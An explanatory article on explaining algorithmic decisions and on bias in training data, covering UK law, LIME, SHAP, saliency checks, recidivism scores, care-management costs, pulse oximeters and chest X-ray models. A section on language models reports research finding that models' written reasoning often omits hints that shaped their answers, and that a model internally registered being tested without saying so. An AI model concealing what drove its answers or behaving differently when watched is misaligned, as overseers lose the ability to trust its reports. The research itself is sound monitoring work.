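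Under the act, the police and other criminal justice bodies no longer need a law to authorise every automated decision with serious adverse effects. They need explicit consent or legal authority only when the decision uses sensitive data. They must normally offer the same safeguards as other organisations, but can withhold them where necessary, for example to protect an investigation or the enforcement of a sentence. A person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A prisoner might therefore get a human review without learning that software made the original decision.

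The UK regulator's guidance describes a much fuller explanation than the act requires. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020. It distinguishes six types of explanation, which a prison that scores inmates to set their security levels might give as follows:

- **Rationale:** which facts led to this prisoner's score, in plain language.
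- **Responsibility:** who built and runs the system, and whom he can ask for a review.
- **Data:** what information the prison used about him, and what data the developers used to train the model.
- **Fairness:** how the developers looked for bias, and whether the prison treated him like similar prisoners.
- **Safety and performance:** how accurate and reliable the scores are.
- **Impact:** how the prison considered and monitors the effects on prisoners.

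Only the rationale and part of the data explanation are about how the model reached his score. The information on fairness and performance would help him judge whether the prison should have used the score. But the guidance is not binding, and the ICO put it under review after the 2025 act. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the ICO opened a consultation on 31 March 2026 on new guidance about automated decisions.

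## How is an explanation of a model's output computed?

An interpretable model's own calculation serves as the explanation of its output. Explaining a black-box model's output requires a second program, which usually changes the input and records how the output changes. Different programs measure slightly different things, so two of them can produce different explanations for the same score even if both calculate correctly.

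### Models that people can read directly

The developers of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rounded its weights. Rudin (2018) warns in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that points sheets made by rounding tend to be inaccurate. The program RiskSLIM avoids this problem by considering only whole-number points from the start. It looks for the points between −10 and 10 that best fit the past cases and adds a penalty for each factor on the sheet, so a factor stays only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty.

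One RiskSLIM sheet estimates the chance that a person will be arrested within three years of release:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

Totals from −1 to 4 correspond to risks of 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%. A man released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has 2 points and a risk of 73.1%. If he were released at 30, he would have 1 point and a risk of 50.0%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7, which raises the risk by 23 percentage points from a total of 1 to 2 but by only 7 from 3 to 4.

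A rule list is even shorter. Rudin and colleagues' program CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced this one from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
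4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where the developer chooses λ. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by reducing errors by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but the program can rule out most of them without trying them, and it took less than a minute to find the best one for Broward County. A 19-year-old man arrested for the first time can see at once that this list condemns him for his age and sex alone.

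An additive model gives each factor its own curve and adds the results. The curve for age might fall steeply until 30 and then flatten, a shape that a single weight can't represent. A reader can still look up each factor separately. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues entered an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes on FICO's data.

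### LIME: a simple model around one case

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply for cases close to a particular patient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea in a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which works on any model:

1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a medical note or patches of a scan.
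2. Make many copies of the case, each with some of the parts removed at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
5. Fit a short weighted sum to those outputs, using only a few of the parts.

LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here f is the original model, π weights the copies by closeness, L measures how badly g matches f on the weighted copies, and Ω penalises complexity. In one illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

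LIME can uncover a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell posts in an atheist newsgroup from posts in a Christian one, and it correctly classified about 94% of the posts set aside for testing. LIME showed that the model relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", so it would have been useless on text from anywhere else. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheist group.

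The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. If a model labels every brown-tinted photograph "retro", no single patch explains the label, because the tint covers the whole image. A short sum also fits badly if the model's output changes abruptly near the case, although LIME can measure and report the mismatch. And because LIME draws its copies at random, a second run on the same patient may produce a different list of symptoms. The list itself gives a doctor no sign of such uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook.

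### Shapley values: dividing a score among its inputs

The most widely used form of feature attribution borrows a formula from game theory, where the economist Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Suppose a model estimates the risk of rearrest from two factors:

| | No prior arrests | Prior arrests |
|---|---|---|
| **Older** | 20% | 30% |
| **Young** | 40% | 70% |

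A model gives a young man with prior arrests a risk of 70% and an older man with none a risk of 20%. To find how much of the 50-point difference is due to the arrests, we start with the older man and add the two factors one at a time, in each order. If the arrests come first, they raise the risk from 20% to 30%, or 10 points. If youth comes first, the arrests then raise it from 40% to 70%, or 30 points. The Shapley value of the arrests is the average, 20 points. Youth adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 30 points. The two values add up to the 50-point difference.

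With more factors, the method averages over every order in which they could be added. The share of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are n factors, and the sum covers every set S of factors that leaves out i. |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the model's output given only those factors. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to that number (3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is defined as 1). The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. In the example, S is either empty or contains only youth, and the first bracket is ½ in both cases. The share for arrests is therefore ½ × (30 − 20) + ½ × (70 − 40) = 20.

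*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned this into a practical method called SHAP. The paper showed that, among methods that explain an output by adding up shares, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares plus the comparison case's risk must add up to the output, a missing factor must get no share, and a factor's share must not shrink if the model changes so that the factor contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee all three. But calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of factors, which is 512 for the PSA's nine factors and more than a billion for 30. SHAP therefore estimates the shares from a sample of combinations, using a weighted fit much like LIME's.

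In the first table, the young man's risk without his arrests is 40%. He might misread the arrests' 20-point share as meaning that it would be 50%. The share is smaller than the full 30-point drop because youth and arrests together add 20 points beyond their separate effects, and the method credits half of that to each.

### The comparison case changes the shares

The example compared him with an older man who had no arrests, but other comparisons are just as legitimate. The last row of this table compares him with the average of a population divided equally among the four combinations.

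| Compared with | Comparison risk | Share for arrests | Share for youth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older man, no arrests | 20% | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Young man, no arrests | 40% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Older man, prior arrests | 30% | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Average of the population | 40% | 12.5 | 17.5 | 30 |

Every row is correct and describes the same model. An official who wanted to play down the arrests could truthfully use the third row, so people who receive such shares need to know which comparison was used. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) notes that the same model can have many different Shapley values despite the uniqueness proof. The proof applies only once somebody has decided what it means for a factor to be absent.

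Some software uses a comparison case in which every input is zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that this can produce odd results, because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. If age were an input, the software would compare a defendant with a newborn. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites Google's advice to use a single comparison case only if it is an informative reference. A normal laboratory value might qualify in medicine, but a criminal record has no obvious equivalent.

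Using a population avoids picking one person, but when factors are correlated, filling in missing facts from people chosen at random can create impossible cases, such as an 18-year-old who has spent 20 years in prison. The software can instead draw only on people who match the facts already included, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* shows that this splits credit between correlated factors. Suppose a model uses only arrests, and the people with arrests are exactly those who live in one district. The district would then get half the credit, even though the model never uses it.

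The shares also depend on which output the software explains. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) found that the most important factor, and even whether a factor counts for or against, can differ between a probability and the yes-or-no decision based on it. Suppose the prison in the example labels anyone above 50% "high risk". Youth and arrests together raise the percentage above 50%, but neither does alone, so each gets half the credit for the label, while youth gets 60% of the credit for the percentage.

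*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of these versions on the same models, and none did best on every measure of faithfulness, stability and brevity. The version with an all-zeros comparison did best on one faithfulness test, which removes the top-ranked factors and checks how quickly the model's output becomes uncertain. However, its rankings did not match those of the versions that draw on a real population.

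### Heat maps and scrambled networks

A scan has too many pixels for anyone to read a list of their shares, so software usually colours the image instead. The simplest heat map uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. GradCAM applies the same idea to a late layer of the network, where each unit covers a larger part of the image, so it produces broad patches. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels, which leaves crisp outlines. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a comparison image, often a blank one, to the real one.

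Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) suspected that some heat maps with crisp, convincing outlines had little to do with the model, so they ran two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. Second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network to memorise the wrong labels. This network was right more than 95% of the time on its training images but no better than guessing on new ones. A heat map that depends on what the model has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

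When Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's layers, the gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation and from its combination with GradCAM stayed almost the same however many layers were scrambled. With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird was still visible after the network had lost much of what it had learned, although the method's results had changed as to which pixels counted for the answer and which against. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using any training data, and its pictures looked much like some of the heat maps. If a map would look the same for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, a radiologist can't use it to learn how the real network connects a scan to a disease.

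These results depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks where each picture contained several objects but only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the tests on these tasks, so its earlier failure does not prove that it always ignores the model. Passing proves even less, because a map can change when the model is scrambled and still highlight the wrong things, and for ordinary images nobody knows what the correct map would be. The tests are still useful as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied one of them even to a network designed to be interpretable.

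Even a faithful map would show only which parts of the image the network was sensitive to. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the map of the evidence for "husky" looks nearly identical to the map of the evidence for "flute". A radiologist shown only the map for "pneumonia" should also ask for the one for "no pneumonia".

### When two methods disagree

Data scientists often try several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan under one method and towards approving it under another.

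Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement in several ways. Suppose one method ranks a defendant's top three factors as arrests, age and employment, while another ranks them as age, arrests and housing. The rankings share two of the three factors, so their feature agreement is 2/3. Their rank agreement is zero, because it counts only shared factors in the same position. Across four datasets and six methods, the researchers found frequent disagreement, whatever the type of model. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

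Some disagreement between methods is harmless, because LIME and SHAP measure different things and changing the comparison case can reorder the factors. But a patient or defendant normally gets one explanation and cannot know that another method would have named a different main reason. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. Developers would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model.

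### What would have changed the result?

"With one fewer prior arrest, the score would be medium" is a counterfactual explanation. To find one, software tries altered versions of the case, keeps those that change the result, and reports the one that differs least from the original. The EU's Court of Justice suggested something close to this in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Anyone who can run the model can check the explanation by entering the altered facts, which is a practical advantage over LIME and SHAP.

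It is hard to decide which change is smallest. The CORELS list predicts arrest for a 22-year-old man with two prior offences. It would predict no arrest if he had one prior offence or if he were 24. No fact about the model makes one offence a smaller change than two years of age, so somebody has to choose a scale for comparing them. Both explanations are true, but one draws his attention to his record and the other to his age, and he can't change either now.

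Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person and doesn't reflect facts outside the data. A judge who knows that a defendant has just found a job can't tell from "one arrest fewer" how much the job should count. A counterfactual is better for catching a mistake. If the man really has only one prior offence, he now knows that correcting the record will change the prediction.

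### Similar past cases

Software can explain a prediction about a new scan by showing the most similar past scans with their confirmed diagnoses, much as doctors often reason from earlier patients. These cases are a faithful explanation if the model makes its prediction by taking a vote among them, but if a separate program picks them afterwards, they may have played no part in the result.

Rudin describes a neural network that identifies a bird's species by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes. The prototypes are parts of images that the network selects during training, such as the head or throat of a particular species. The network scores how closely the parts of a new photograph match the prototypes, and a weighted sum of those scores determines the species. It was about as accurate as the black-box networks her colleagues adapted to build it.

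The last step is easy to follow, but a deep network still computes the similarity. A reader can see that the network matched one throat with another, but not whether it did so because of colour, texture or lighting. Two lung scans could match because of the scanner used rather than because they show the same disease.

### The written reasons of a language model

A language model can write an explanation of its own output. If a doctor asks why it suggested a drug, it generates the answer like any other text, by choosing likely next words, so the answer may not match the computation that produced the suggestion. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. That text can influence the answer because the model uses it as input, but the model may also use information that it never writes down.

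Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer by planting a hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 about 39% of the time.

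Those models are now old, but more capable models still have this problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their reasoning inside the network, readers can learn less about it from the text.

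Another approach translates a model's internal activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of numbers from inside the network into a description in words, and the other reconstructs the numbers from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which Claude's internal activity indicated that it was being tested but its written output didn't say so, and they confirmed their findings with other methods.

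However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so a description could contain a false detail and still help to recover the numbers. Lindsey reports that translating activity into text is proving workable and that Anthropic uses tools that do this in its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Lindsey's team has also moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Courts and hospitals should therefore not expect a complete account of a large language model's decisions soon. For now, a doctor can check whether the potassium result a model cites is in the patient's record. To find out whether the result affected the advice, someone would have to change it and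 run the model again.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin concludes that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions, rather than trying to explain them better:

1. A post hoc explanation can't match the model perfectly, or it could replace the model.
2. So it will be wrong in some cases, and users often can't tell which.
3. Interpretable models have no such gap, and are often just as accurate.
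4. So institutions should use an interpretable model for serious decisions whenever one performs as well.

The first step is strongest against methods that build a substitute for the whole model. If a substitute gives the same answer as the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes the model in one case in ten. Even a perfect match would not be enough, because the substitute might reach the same answers from different facts. The first step applies less well to a counterfactual explanation, which makes one narrow claim that anyone with access to the model can check.

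Rudin supports the third step by arguing that if many models predict well, at least one of them is probably simple. Limited data are rarely enough to identify one best model, and very different methods often predict about equally well. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one. The search takes expertise and computing time, which Rudin thinks are a small burden compared with the harm from a flawed model in a court or a hospital.

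She also argues that complicated tools invite clerical errors. If staff make a mistake in 1% of answers, more than half of COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one. With 137 questions, the figure is about 75%. But most of those questions do not feed into the risk scores. The violence score uses two ages and 25 questions, so about 24% of violence scores would include a mistake at the same error rate. The general risk score uses six inputs, so about 6% would. The PSA uses nine factors, so its shorter length is an advantage over the violence score but perhaps not over the general one.

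### What the recidivism evidence shows

The evidence for her third step is strongest in criminal justice. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time when predicting whether defendants in Broward County would be rearrested. A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. A more flexible model with seven factors did no better than the formula. Rudin reports that on data from the same county, the CORELS list has true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS.

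This evidence undermines the argument for secret models more directly than the argument for complex ones. COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret, so outperforming it doesn't show that simple models can match complex ones. Better evidence for that comes from Dressel and Farid's flexible model and from other studies Rudin cites, in which standard machine learning and interpretable methods predicted recidivism about equally well under many definitions of recidivism.

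Results from one county don't show how well a formula would perform elsewhere, and being short doesn't make a tool good if it is wrong about a third of defendants. The most likely reason for the tie is that the available records contain limited information about what a person will do in the next two years, and a more complex model can't extract information that isn't there.

Images are different because a single pixel means nothing by itself and the useful patterns involve thousands of pixels, so they can't be reduced to a short list of factors on a points sheet. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in accuracy on images. Her prototype network suggests that a model can be made somewhat readable without losing much accuracy, but it was tested on bird photographs, which are weak evidence about tumours, and it is still mostly opaque. A hospital that insisted on a fully readable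 model for chest X-rays would probably miss more disease. It has much less reason to assume that it needs a black box for predictions from a few dozen laboratory results and diagnoses.

Rudin proposes two rules that would allow for this difference. The stricter rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker rule would let companies sell black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A prison could then see whether a secret score predicts better than age and prior convictions, and a hospital could see how many more tumours the neural network finds than an interpretable model does.

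## How does bias get into the training data?

Training data is biased when the records misrepresent some groups of people more than others. This affects interpretable models as much as black boxes, because both learn to predict whatever the records contain. Testing often fails to reveal the bias, since developers usually test a model on records from the same source. The bias can come from the choice of label, instruments that work badly on some people, a shortage of data about some groups, and past decisions recorded as facts.

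### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems offer extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses to patients with complex needs. These programs are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who will need the most care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The paper cites industry estimates that organisations apply such tools to roughly 200 million Americans a year.

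The software predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and past costs. Its makers left race out. The hospital that supplied the data automatically put forward patients who scored in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and health.

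| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Next year's costs, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Next year's costs, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had 26% more chronic conditions. Their blood pressure and laboratory results were also worse.

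The two findings are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, work and child care, that Black patients have less trust in the health system, and that some doctors treat them differently.

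The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model rated highest.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
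| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients, which would matter to an insurer forecasting its spending. But there is little reason to choose expensive patients over sicker ones for a program that serves people with complex health needs.

The doctors who made the final decisions corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with the same score, and 26.9% if they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score. Administrative rules missing from the data may explain some of this, but the result weakens the case that human decision-makers will make up for a flawed score.

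The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The fix was fairly easy because the diagnoses were already in the records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* suggests that developers could catch such a problem early. Its method, AEquity, identified the least biased of the same three labels using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients.

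Even the number of chronic conditions is a proxy label, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often for the same symptoms, the third model may still underestimate their needs.

### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Risk scores in criminal justice usually predict re-arrest, because courts and police have no record of undetected crimes. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people leave prison and behave identically, but police watch the first group more closely.

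| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 300 | 300 |
| Share of reoffenders whom police detect | 60% | 40% |
| People recorded as re-arrested | 180 | 120 |
| Recorded risk | 18% | 12% |

A model that predicts re-arrest perfectly will rate the first group 1.5 times as risky as the second, although the true risk is 30% in both. Testing the model on more arrest records would not reveal this discrepancy, because the model predicts re-arrest accurately. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing algorithms predict measured crime, which partly reflects closer scrutiny of some groups.

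Researchers can't tell from arrest records alone whether this has happened. The records would look the same if 360 people in the first group and 240 in the second had reoffended and police had caught half of each. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need other data, such as surveys of victims, which have errors of their own. A health system can replace costs with diagnoses, but a court has no equally good replacement for arrests. Convictions would exclude some people whom police arrested wrongly, but would still miss everyone whom police never caught.

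Arrests also distort the inputs. The RiskSLIM points sheet adds a point for two or more prior arrests. If a person has committed three offences and police detect each one independently at the rates above, the chance of getting that point is 65% in the first group and 35% in the second. The same difference in policing can therefore raise a person's score and later make the score look correct.

The gap can also grow over time. If a probation service responds to the scores by watching the first group even more closely, the detection rate for that group might rise from 60% to 70%. The next set of records would contain 210 re-arrests for the group instead of 180, and a model trained on them would rate the first group 1.75 times as risky as the second.

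Some labels depend less on policing than others. Police find drugs mostly by looking for them, whereas victims report many burglaries whether or not an officer is nearby. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) also predicts missed hearings, and a court knows about every defendant who fails to appear. That label is still imperfect if the judge wants to know whether someone will flee, because it doesn't distinguish a defendant who fled from one whose bus was late.

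### Instruments that work less well on darker skin

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a body part, often a finger. Melanin absorbs some of the light, and the device can show a safe level when the true level is too low. At the University of Michigan Hospital in 2020, staff took blood samples within 10 minutes of oximeter readings. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed a level below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

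The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* concludes that oximeters probably miss low oxygen more often in Black patients than in White patients. Patients with undetected low oxygen fare worse in general, but the review found too little evidence for firm conclusions about how much this disparity harms Black patients.

*Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* points out that these readings end up in the electronic records that developers use to build AI. Suppose a hospital trains a model to warn staff when a patient's oxygen is about to fall below 90%, and takes its labels from oximeters. If a patient's true level fell to 87% while the oximeter showed 93%, the training data will show that no warning was needed. The model then learns not to warn staff about similar patients, and a test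 that uses other oximeter readings will count the missing warnings as correct.

Sleep clinics have a similar problem. They often judge the severity of sleep apnoea by counting the breathing disturbances that reduce a patient's oxygen reading by at least 4%. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) reports that researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, analysed two large groups of volunteers. The share of disturbances that met the 4% rule was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one group and 20% lower in the other.

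The researchers also scored severity by the heart's response to each disturbance and found no comparable racial difference. In Black participants, the heart-based score was associated with later cardiovascular events or death, while the oxygen-based scores were not significantly associated with them. Black participants' lower oxygen-based scores are therefore more likely to reflect oximeter error than milder apnoea. A model trained on those scores would probably learn that Black patients have milder apnoea.

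The first author, Ali Azarbarzin, argues for making the measurements accurate for everyone instead of setting different diagnostic thresholds for different races. American regulators have been slow to require such accuracy. The FDA's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends how makers should test the devices, partly because of concerns about skin pigmentation. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the draft is only a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Better oximeters also wouldn't correct the readings already stored in hospital records.

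### Groups that the data leaves out

Training reduces a model's average error, and mistakes about a small group have little effect on that average. If 500 of 10,000 skin photographs show dark skin, a model that is right about 95% of the light-skinned patients and 60% of the dark-skinned ones is still 93% accurate overall. A hospital that sees only the overall figure would not know that the model is much less accurate for dark-skinned patients.

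Skin conditions can look different on darker skin. Redness, for example, is harder to see. A network trained on few images of darker skin has little opportunity to learn these differences. *Healthcare in Europe* lists the need for more images of people of colour among the obstacles to the clinical use of AI that checks moles for cancer. Unless developers record skin tone consistently, they can't measure the shortage or its effect on accuracy.

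Chest X-rays are a better-studied example. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three public collections, separately and together, totalling 707,626 images. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with disease whom the network labelled as healthy. In MIMIC-CXR, the collection from a Boston hospital, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. It was more common still among patients in some combinations of these groups. For instance, the network missed disease in Hispanic women more often than in White women.

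The network missed disease more often in these groups but raised fewer false alarms, so it was biased toward labelling them healthy rather than just less accurate. A shortage of images can't fully explain this, because women supplied 48% of the images in the Boston collection and Black patients supplied about 19% of the images with a recorded race.

The pattern did not hold in a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where the network missed disease most often in men and in patients over 80. The test included very few patients over 80. The NIH hospital also admits only patients with illnesses its doctors are studying, so this collection is a poor guide to ordinary hospitals.

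Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, questioned how much of the racial gap was due to the models. Black patients in these collections were younger on average, and in the Boston collection 38% of their scans had no finding, compared with 29% for White patients. They therefore built test sets in which the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and the same rates of disease. In the table, CheXpert is a collection from Stanford, and a pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

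| | White, original test | Black, original test | White, balanced test | Black, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with disease called healthy, CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Scans with disease called healthy, MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Pleural effusions found, CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Pleural effusions found, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

Balancing the test sample removed most of the gap in scans wrongly called healthy but left the gap for pleural effusions almost unchanged. A developer who responded to the first gap by collecting more X-rays of Black patients might therefore achieve little. However, hospitals don't treat a balanced sample of patients, so Black patients at a hospital like the one in Boston would still be more likely to have their scans wrongly called healthy, whatever the cause.

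### Past decisions recorded as the truth

A label often records what a doctor or an official decided, and the decision may have been wrong. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have the same lung disease, but radiologists detected it in only 90 of the first group and 70 of the second. The other 40 patients enter the data as healthy. A network that copies the radiologists perfectly will score 100% when developers test it against these records, even though it misses 10 sick patients in the first group and 30 in the second.

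The X-ray collections may have a similar problem. Their labels come from clinical records, often through a program that reads the radiologist's report, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that the labels are "not an unbiased ground truth". Doctors are known to miss chronic lung disease more often in Black patients than in White ones. The program could add its own errors, and nobody had tested whether it worked equally well for different groups.

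Past decisions can differ considerably between groups of patients, for example in pain treatment. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites research on emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid. A model trained to predict which patients get opioids would learn to recommend them less often for women. Its developers might not notice, because reproducing this difference would make its predictions more accurate.

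Courts produce the same kind of data. One of the PSA's nine factors is a prior sentence to incarceration, which reflects an earlier judge's choice as well as the defendant's conduct. If two people committed the same offence and only one went to prison, that person gets a higher score the next time they are assessed.

A model can show larger differences between groups than the experts it is supposed to match, so copying human decisions does not explain all of its bias. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with written reports, without a list of diagnoses. On 666 X-rays from the Stanford collection, it was at least as accurate as three radiologists, but its rates of missed disease differed considerably more between groups than theirs did. On a Spanish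 collection, its rate of missed disease differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

### Why deleting race from the inputs is not enough

The care management software reproduced the racial difference in spending without using race, because it predicted future costs partly from past ones. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* gives another example, of a hospital that wanted to assign case managers to patients likely to go home soon. Its model learned that people from poorer postcodes tend to stay longer, so it would have directed help away from them. The hospital abandoned the model before using it.

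Removing race from a medical image is much harder than deleting a postcode from a table. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from their scans alone. Radiologists generally believe that this task is almost impossible. The researchers measured success by the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from hospitals that the networks had not seen in training, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

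The researchers could not find out how the networks did it. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and build together gave about 0.65. The networks still worked when the researchers removed bone density information, and when they filtered the images so heavily that a person could see no anatomy in them. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole, so a developer can't solve the problem by blanking out part of the scan.

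These results may not extend to every type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and did not transfer well between hospitals. Their limited success in predicting race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large samples.

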